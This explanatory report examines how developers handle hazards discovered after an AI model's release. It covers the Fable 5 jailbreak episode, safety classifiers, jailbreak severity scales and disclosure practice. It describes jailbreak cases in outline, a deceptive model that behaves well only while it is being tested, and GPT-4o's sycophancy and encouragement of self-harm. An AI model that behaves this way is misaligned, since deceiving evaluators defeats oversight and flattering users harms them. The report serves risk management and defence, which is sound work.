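# What can be done about AI models already released when a new hazard is discovered

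## How a hazard comes to light after release, and what can still be changed

An AI model is a large file of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that a developer has tuned by training. Before release, developers test the model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, which are measures that stop it from giving harmful help. Testing doesn't catch everything, and weeks or months later somebody may find a way around the safeguards or discover that the model can do something nobody had thought to try. The developer's options then depend mostly on who has the weights.

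A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. Users can send it requests but can't access its weights, so the company can alter the model or switch it off for everybody. Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic, works this way. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own computer and modify them. People fine-tune such models (train them further on new data), merge them, compress them or remove their safeguards, and each result is a derivative that exists independently of the original.

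In *Deployment corrections*, an early attempt to plan for trouble after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) traced such trouble either to dangers that pre-release tests had missed or to later improvements in the model's performance. They expected tests to miss some dangers because testing tools were immature, the range of possible uses was too wide to cover, and some dangers arise only when a model interacts with other systems or determined adversaries. They also thought a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

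### How an unchanged model becomes more dangerous

The most familiar way a hazard comes to light is through a jailbreak, a manner of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a short first session. Anthropic said at the time that it probably could not rule such jailbreaks out. Researchers at Amazon then found a new way of prompting Fable 5, with its weights unchanged, that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit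 one.

A jailbreak technique may work on many requests, or on other companies' models. A hazard class is a group of related dangers with one cause. The term is useful because blocking one prompt can leave the other dangers in place.

A hazard can also come to light when someone measures an ability for the first time. When Anthropic gave a limited group access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it knew the model could find programming errors in encryption software. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model could also find flaws in the underlying mathematics. One target was HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which had survived two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, the model found an attack that cut the expected work of recovering a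 key for a small version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody uses HAWK yet, so the finding put no one's data at risk, but a model already in customers' hands had an ability its developer had not described at release. Tests can also reveal such abilities before release. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December that, over the preceding months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing models they had not yet released.

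Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Better elicitation can make an old model more capable. In Anthropic's cryptography work, for example, Mythos Preview was asked to improve the known attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and at first wrote that the task was hopeless. A researcher had built a scaffold, the software that lets a model run experiments and keep working, and then added a few short messages, mostly encouragement and reminders to aim high. Within days the model had found an attack on a weakened version of AES that ran 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one.

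Sometimes money is enough. Models work in tokens, fragments of text, and every test sets a limit on how many a model may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised those limits by one to three orders of magnitude over published defaults and let models submit answers repeatedly. For each run they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score, which shows how performance grows with spending. The results varied a lot by subject:

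- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. The sample was only 12 problems and the spread between models was nearly as large as the gain.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that already allows large budgets, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points.
- On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they hit the limit of 50 million tokens, so the researchers had not found the ceiling.

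These scores count the best of many attempts, and in the hacking exercises the software told the model when it had succeeded. Scoring this way overstates how well a model would do ordinary office work. It seems fairer for hacking, where an attacker can usually tell soon whether an exploit works. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* similarly reports that on simulated networks, moving from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical skill. In another set of AISI's cyber tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with larger budgets. A developer who tested at a modest budget may therefore have an accurate score for that budget but misjudge what a well-funded user can get from the model.

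A developer can also change a model's weights without changing its name. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before. O'Brien and colleagues had worried about this kind of small update reaching users without a new risk assessment.

Finally, a harmful tendency may become visible only in wide use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside evaluation after the release found that the model flattered and agreed with its users excessively, a fault known as sycophancy, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI performed a rollback, replacing the deployed model with an earlier version. The problem arose without an attacker or a hidden skill. Tests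 of dangerous abilities are not designed to detect such a tendency, which is spread over very many ordinary conversations.

### The Fable 5 episode in dates

The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 is the most complete public example so far of a response to a hazard found after release. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

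- **9 June 2026.** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the general public. It gives Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.
- **By 12 June.** The US government learns of the report by Amazon's researchers.
- **12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time.** Anthropic receives an export control directive that bars every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cannot reliably check nationality in real time, so it cuts off all users worldwide. Its other models stay available.
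- **26 June.** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June.** The government lifts the controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Anthropic restores access on its own services and sets about re-enabling Fable 5 on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Reporters confirmed the outline. A US official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Kahn (2026) described the same scope in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, and Stanciuc (2026) reported the end of the controls in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic disputed the severity of the finding and the case for a withdrawal, and it trained a new classifier before Fable 5 came back.

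### The layers around a model

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and those refusals are part of the model's weights. Anthropic also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems outside the model that check requests and outputs and block those they classify as harmful. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request or output, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user.

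Anthropic set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer bad ones get through. Innocent requests that are blocked are called false positives. In early data the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average is a poor guide to how often they fire for biologists or security engineers, whose ordinary work falls in the blocked areas.

Access rules determine who may use which version of a model, and they can matter a great deal. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one set of weights but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

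The remaining layer, monitoring, works partly after the fact. Anthropic required all traffic on models of this class to be kept for 30 days so that it could detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it planned to make them narrow or expensive, notice them quickly and shut them down. This approach is known as defence in depth.

### Who can change what

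O'Brien and colleagues sorted the restrictions a developer can place on a released model into five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often people call the model, removing or filtering features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. They wrote about hosted models and said such restrictions are largely unenforceable on open ones. The table groups these restrictions and adds retraining and monitoring.

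| Lever | Hosted by the developer | Resold through a cloud | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the refusals | Developer replaces the model for all users | Developer retrains; the new version must also go live on the cloud | Developer can publish a new version; old copies stay as they were |
| Tighten safety classifiers | Developer | Developer's classifiers can come with the model; the cloud can add filters | Whoever runs the copy, who can also switch them off |
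| Limit users, volume or uses | Developer | Cloud, through its customer accounts; developer, through its terms | Licence terms on paper; a host can limit only its own customers |
| Monitor traffic | Developer | Developer or cloud, as their agreement provides | Nobody centrally |
| Roll back or suspend | Developer | Developer and cloud together | Developer can stop distribution; downloaded copies keep working |

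The available measures differ in precision as well as in who controls them. The June directive called for restricting particular users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it used the least precise measure it had.

The cloud column covers different arrangements, even within one company. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, offered Fable 5 by two routes from the first day. Anthropic operates one, Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon handles billing and sign-in, so the model is in practice developer-hosted. The other, Amazon Bedrock, keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure, but the classifiers still apply. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's documentation page on Bedrock, when a request is blocked, the customer's software receives a refusal that includes the category of restriction, and customers should build their software to expect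 this. This advice matters to downstream deployers, the businesses and people who build products on someone else's model, because a stricter classifier can suddenly break part of a product even if the product's own code hasn't changed.

Monitoring of Fable 5 on Bedrock has moved from Anthropic to AWS. At launch, AWS required customers to opt in to data sharing before they could use the model. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic received prompts and outputs, kept them for 30 days and could have staff review them, whereas the data for every earlier model on Bedrock had stayed with Amazon. By November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated that AWS itself stores the traffic for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what a classifier flags, and does not pass the data to model providers. Some eligible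 customers are exempt from storage until the end of 2026. Customers worried about confidentiality presumably prefer the new arrangement, but Anthropic now depends on AWS to see whether anyone is using a new jailbreak on Bedrock.

For open-weight models, the table's last column mostly lists things the developer cannot do. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face when they wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way. It could ask for delisting, the removal of the files from a platform, which would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work and people could keep sharing them. Users can switch off any external filter with no effort. Further training also weakens the trained refusals, and people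 have already made thousands of derivatives with the aim of disabling the safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that protection against tampering can at best make tampering onerous.

AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary models. Developers of hosted models may therefore have less than a year before comparable abilities appear in open weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

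Some open-weight models run on servers where a company could monitor their use. For example, AWS offers gpt-oss-120b through Bedrock and can suspend customers who break its terms. However, AWS stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's proprietary models but exempts gpt-oss-120b from this, and a suspended customer can download the same weights and run the model elsewhere.

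## Confirming the finding and rating its severity

Once somebody reports a hazard, the developer has to establish whether it is real and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions on the same day. A source at Anthropic told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that in a call at 1 pm on 12 June, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. That evening Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

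### From a report to a confirmed finding

Two weeks later, Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), proposed four steps in the center's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026): receive the report, reproduce the attack and its variants, run it against models from across the industry, and then assess the severity. Hayum wanted a government office to do this, but a developer has to do much the same.

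Somebody first has to save the evidence: the prompts and outputs, the exact version of the model, the date, the tools it could use, the spending limit and the number of failed attempts. A hosted model can change from one week to the next under the same name, so a finding without a version and a date may be impossible to check. Anthropic keeps traffic on models of this class for only 30 days, and those logs are the best record of whether anybody else has used the technique. Second-hand descriptions are a poor substitute. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, although by then it had reviewed a report of one technique.

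The next step is to reproduce the result. A model's answers vary from run to run, so one success shows only that the result is possible, and the developer needs to know how often it occurs. A specialist also needs to read the output. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of the data company Scale AI, recommends scoring the user's request separately from the model's answer. It also recommends testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, since attackers use it that way, and having security experts judge what it built. The two scores can differ, because an alarming request may produce useless code and a harmless-looking request may produce something dangerous. Amazon's report raised a dispute of the second kind.

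Testers then vary the wording, the target and the task to see how widely the technique works. Anthropic distinguishes three outcomes. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests that the classifiers block out of caution (the "safety margin"). A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one behaviour that the company actually wants to block. The most serious outcome is a universal jailbreak.

To tell a minor jailbreak from a harmful one, the developer needs a list of what its safeguards are supposed to stop. Anthropic published one for cybersecurity in early July, with four categories:

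- **Prohibited use** covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** covers work that security professionals do every day but that looks the same when a criminal does it, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking in. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users.
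- **Low-risk dual use** leans towards defence. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and fixing flaws that somebody has already identified. A block here is probably a false positive.

Helping someone find a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it, and low-risk if they can. So a developer can't tell which category a jailbreak falls into until it has tried the same task on other companies' models.

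### Comparing with other models, and testing old ones again

Anthropic ran that comparison on Amazon's findings. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also got the report's one exploit demonstration from all eight other models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

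For a fair comparison, the other models should get the same code, tools and budget, and the tester should note whether they needed a bypass of their own. Anthropic said on 12 June that they didn't. Someone arguing the government's side could argue that the choice of task matters more. If other models match the outputs in a report, those outputs weren't unusual, but a bypass that produced ordinary results on easy code might still produce extraordinary ones on hard code. Testers can check this by trying the bypass on difficult flaws and comparing the results with those of a less restricted version of the same model, in this case Mythos 5.

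A new elicitation method, such as a better scaffold or a larger budget, makes earlier test results out of date for every model it works on. The developer should therefore list the models it still has in service and repeat its dangerous-capability tests on each of them with the new method. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, argues more generally that the unit of risk is increasingly the whole system of model, surrounding software, tools and autonomy. It argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the danger.

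Older models are easy to overlook because newer ones get the attention. But Anthropic uses an older model, Opus 4.8, to answer requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. If a new method made Opus 4.8 much better at hacking, the company would be passing its most suspicious requests to a model whose test results were no longer valid. Repeatedly testing many models is practical. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI safeguards, lists results for 54 models on the same chemical and biological misuse tests.

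### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After testing, the developer has to turn the results into a rating that others can understand. Software security has a standard for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no equivalent in June, but Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

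An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools or models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
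| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and prompting skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, specifically whether the output helps experts or only beginners, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of many still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to supply.

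A jailbreak's discoverability can change even if the model and the technique don't. A jailbreak can score zero while its finder keeps it private, then get the full score the day someone posts it online. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level for techniques that a standard testing effort would find.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. Anthropic says the assessor might raise it if, for example, one output is dangerous enough on its own, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings.

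Adding the scores makes sense if each point on an axis stands for a multiple of the risk, since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities. The zero rule also fits this reading, because the product should be zero if the technique gives an attacker nothing, and an ordinary sum of positive scores can't be zero.

Simple addition, though, gives a technique with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere the same total as one with a gain of 1 and three points spread over the other axes, even if the first might give an expert a devastating exploit and the second might be a well-known trick of slight use to anybody. The level can be raised in such cases, but that requires judgement, which a scoring system is supposed to reduce.

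The draft had not changed by late November. Meanwhile, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, has taken up the idea. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* on 10 November that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy.

### The same behaviour at two dates

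Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool widely used in Java software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines that someone has jailbroken a model into finding this flaw.

Suppose first that this happens in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is large, so the assessor goes on to the other axes. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, which would limit the total score. But Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as one example of a reason to raise the level.

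Now suppose the same thing happens today, when the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

The Log4Shell example is persuasive partly because attackers gained other ways to find the flaw at the same time as defenders gained scanners and patches. These changes don't always happen together. When a rival company releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, jailbreaking Fable 5 to find such flaws adds less capability, even if nobody has fixed any affected systems. A jailbreak's severity by this measure can therefore fall while the overall danger rises.

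Such drift could be fast. AISI estimated that open models trail the best proprietary ones by four to eight months, so an ability that scores high one year may score nothing the next. Weakly protected models also raise the baseline. When Oathout and colleagues tested models on 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave violating responses 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. Closed models differ too. The testing organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

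The severity rating can depend heavily on whether the assessor compares the model with rivals that an attacker would have to jailbreak first. If a new technique works on five companies' models, each company could try it on the other four, get the same answers, and conclude that its own model adds nothing. All five would then rate an industry-wide hazard as informational. To avoid this, each company has to compare its model with what the others provide without the new technique. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from a bug bounty programme for AI models, instead gives a jailbreak a higher score on its 0–10 scale if it affects more models and vendors.

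Capability gain over a moving baseline is still a sensible guide to whether a company should pull its model. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing one model takes a tool away from defenders and barely hinders attackers. But capability gain doesn't show well how much danger people are in, and a developer that wants to know this needs a separate record of what its models can do in absolute terms. Each CJS score should at least include its date and the list of models used in the comparison, so that others can repeat it.

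### What the CNAS axes add

Hayum's proposal also has four axes. Universality measures whether the jailbreak works on a single prompt, on many prompts in one field, or across many fields. Depth measures whether it lasts for one exchange, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is, with little weight given to content that people can already get elsewhere. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

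The main addition is depth, or how long a jailbreak keeps working. A jailbreak that fails after one good answer is much less useful to an attacker than one that holds while the model works through a network for hours. But the first kind may soon be developed into the second. Hayum, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. The CJS scale has no axis for depth, although its breadth axis partly covers it, since a broad technique is more likely to unlock every step of an attack.

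However, Hayum gives no numbers, no rule for combining the four axes and no separate measure of the effort needed to mount an attack. Two assessors could agree on all four axes and still disagree on overall severity.

Both schemes rate a jailbreak technique without considering the system it is used on. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the same jailbreak has different consequences in a customer service chatbot and in an agent with access to production systems. It draws on the history of CVSS, which measures how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer uses CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and instead uses a decision method that accounts for these circumstances. A company that builds a product on Fable 5 would similarly have to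 consider both the CJS level and what its product can access.

### How serious was the Fable 5 bypass?

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and co-author of the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request, then complied with an ordinary defensive one. The researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

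This design let the researchers check the answers, because they knew where the flaws were, but it also limits what the results can show. A public flaw may have been in a model's training data, and a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that has gone unnoticed for years.

Moussouris concluded that the model had done what defenders need it to do and that nobody had bypassed anything. But the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes her as saying that the test scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code through a multistage process. Fortune (2026) reported, though, that the technique as she described it did not unlock the most potent abilities of Mythos, which can find several vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack on its own.

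The administration put more weight on what the model could do without its safeguards. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also complained that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. CyberScoop reports that officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* reports an official's view that other models did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed the level Mythos had reached. It also mentions a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the technique, but the basis for this was unclear, so it is weak evidence.

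The table sets this evidence against both schemes. The ratings are approximate.

| Question | CJS axis | CNAS axis | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks | Nothing or very little, on Anthropic's tests |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth | Universality | Several flaws, all within cybersecurity |
| How long a task does it survive? | No axis | Depth | Several steps, with people doing part of the work |
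| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | No axis | Simple to ask; manual work to get test scripts |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion | Few people at first; public within days |

Under the CJS rules, the rating depends mostly on the top row, capability gain. If the other models matched Fable 5, the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0. If an assessor thinks Fable 5 was slightly faster or more reliable and gives it one point, the other axes also count. Discoverability alone would then add a good deal, because five companies besides Amazon had raised concerns, according to The Decoder, and press coverage soon made the technique public. A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore move the result by more than one level. On the CNAS axes, which have no such threshold, the finding would probably rate low for unlocks and high for diffusion, and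 readers would have to judge the overall severity themselves.

The public evidence favours a low rating. Anthropic named the models it tested and the results it got, and the one outside expert known to have read the report agreed with the company. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its safeguards before and after the fix and found them extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic ran the comparison and chose the reviewer, which weakens the evidence. Its tests were also narrower than the officials' concern, which was what the technique might draw out of the model on harder targets. But the administration published no test results to support that concern, and it lifted the controls within three weeks.

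A low rating doesn't settle what Anthropic should have done on 12 June. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, says there was no jailbreak but still thinks the company should have taken the model down when the government asked. One can defend a short pause on the ground that the tests aren't finished.

### Who does the grading

Anthropic had a great deal to lose from a high rating of its own model, as any developer would. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says that the developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

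The floor rule offers some protection, since a developer can't lower a score once it has added up the points. But the rule doesn't protect the comparison between models, where the temptation to understate the severity is greatest. The developer chooses which models to compare, and if it finds no gain, it never adds up the points, so no floor applies.

Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral body to maintain the scale and suggests the security foundation OWASP, which is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, as are people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies, so the companies would still have a say but would share it with others. Hayum prefers CAISI and the National Security Agency. That would remove the commercial motive, but the June episode suggests that officials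 can have motives of their own.

Developers have to be involved in the assessment because they hold the logs and the less restricted versions of their models. They could reasonably supply the evidence while someone else chooses the comparison models and repeats the test. FAR.AI and Gray Swan already run the same attacks on competing models. Their published scores mostly measure how hard a safeguard is to break, but an assessor also needs to know what an attacker gains by breaking it.

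### Dangers outside cybersecurity

Anthropic wrote the CJS scale for hacking, and several of its rules would work badly for biology. For example, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero on the scale's breadth axis. That is usually sensible for software, where one flaw affects one product and its owner can patch it. But nobody can patch the human body that way, and detailed help with even one dangerous pathogen could be catastrophic.

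The scale also handles expertise in a way that doesn't suit biology. It gives the highest capability gain score to jailbreaks that help experts, on the theory that beginners with a little help remain weak attackers. In biology, a large part of the worry is that a model might bring a beginner up to a level that few people have reached. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends stating which attackers a risk assessment covers, from novices to advanced hacking groups. A biological scale would need to do this before it could score capability gain. It would also need a measure of laboratory skill, since ease of weaponization covers only skill with language models.

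Cyber hazards are also easier to test than biological ones. Anthropic could ask eight other models for an exploit demonstration and see whether it worked. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, points out that models can act directly in the digital environment where cyber threats arise and developers can easily check the results, while safe tests can't fully reproduce an advanced laboratory. An assessor in biology usually has to judge text. For example, 0DIN's test for biological weapons content looks for certain information in the answer, but finding it doesn't show that a person could use it.

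The moving baseline is harder to defend here as well. When many models can find a software flaw, defenders can use them to find and fix it, but there may be no matching improvement in defence when many models can give the same dangerous biological advice. The capability gain from one more jailbreak is zero in both cases. An absolute scale would avoid this problem by rating how dangerous a model is regardless of what its competitors can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, calls for government agencies to set such hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. A developer could use these levels alongside a jailbreak score.

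## Reporting the flaw and deciding when to publish it

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's model has to decide whom to tell and when to make it public. Software security researchers argued about this for decades and mostly settled on coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix the flaw first and the public after an agreed time. AI developers have borrowed parts of this practice, but some steps are hard to carry out because AI models differ from ordinary software.

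### How software security does it

A typical case runs like this:

1. **Private report.** The finder tells the company that makes the software (the vendor) how to reproduce the flaw, while attackers still know nothing about it.
2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms that it has the report. A finder who hears nothing may conclude that only publicity will get a response. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers its websites and other computer systems, promises an acknowledgement within three business days.
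3. **Coordination.** If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors have the same flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff try to verify the report and then contact the vendor. They turn down some valid reports because the severity is low or they lack the time.
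4. **Deadline.** The finder or coordinator sets a date for publication, so that the vendor can't put off the work indefinitely.
5. **Fix.** The vendor writes a patch, and customers get some time to install it.
6. **Public advisory.** The vendor or coordinator announces which versions have the flaw and what customers should do. Many advisories carry a CVE number, a shared identifier that lets everyone see they are discussing the same flaw.

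Organisations disagree about how long the deadline should be. The table compares CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* with the *90+30 policy* of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix | 90 days after telling the vendor |
| Vendor fixes the flaw in time | Vendor can negotiate the date | Details come out 30 days after the patch |
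| Vendor needs longer | Later date if the fix requires hard changes, such as a new technical standard | Up to 14 more days on request |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably earlier, with no fixed period | 7 days, plus up to 3 on request |

CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already a tough deadline for a large organisation. It publishes even when no fix exists because, in its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to disclose them often go public on their own to force the vendor to act.

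Project Zero has also tried announcing a flaw separately from its details. In a trial that began in July 2025, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). This tells customers that a problem exists while giving attackers little they can use.

### Where AI flaws fit badly

A jailbreak often works on several companies' models. The disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) argues that universal jailbreaks are therefore coordination problems rather than bugs in one vendor's product. Software has similar cases, such as a flaw in a code library that thousands of products use, and coordinators exist partly to handle them. In AI, the person who finds the flaw mostly has to do the coordinating. Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to file a separate report with each company.

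Deciding what counts as a fix is also harder. A software company can usually close a flaw for good by correcting the faulty code. An AI developer can make a jailbreak fail more often, but a reworded version may still work, so someone has to decide how rarely it must succeed before the flaw counts as fixed. CERT/CC's exceptions also conflict when a serious jailbreak can't be fully fixed, because CERT/CC publishes sooner when a threat is especially serious and later when the remedy is hard.

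Advisories for ordinary software list version numbers, which customers can compare with their own. A hosted model can change under the same name, so its customers can't tell whether they have the repaired version. A finder who retries the technique and fails can't tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the model just happened to refuse. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer receiving a report needs to know the model, its version, the finder's location and how the finder reached the model (through a website, say, or another company's product), but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name.

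Copies of open-weight models never update automatically. Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch before publishing details so that users can install it, but no waiting period makes it safe to publish a technique that works on weights people have already downloaded. But a determined attacker can already remove an open model's safeguards, and so gains little from a new jailbreak. Publication matters more for services built on open models and for hosted models with the same weakness.

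Many AI companies aren't set up to receive such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI security. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 90% for model extraction (copying a model by querying it). Vendors apparently welcome reports about model theft more readily than reports about harmful uses.

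### One advisory for eight services

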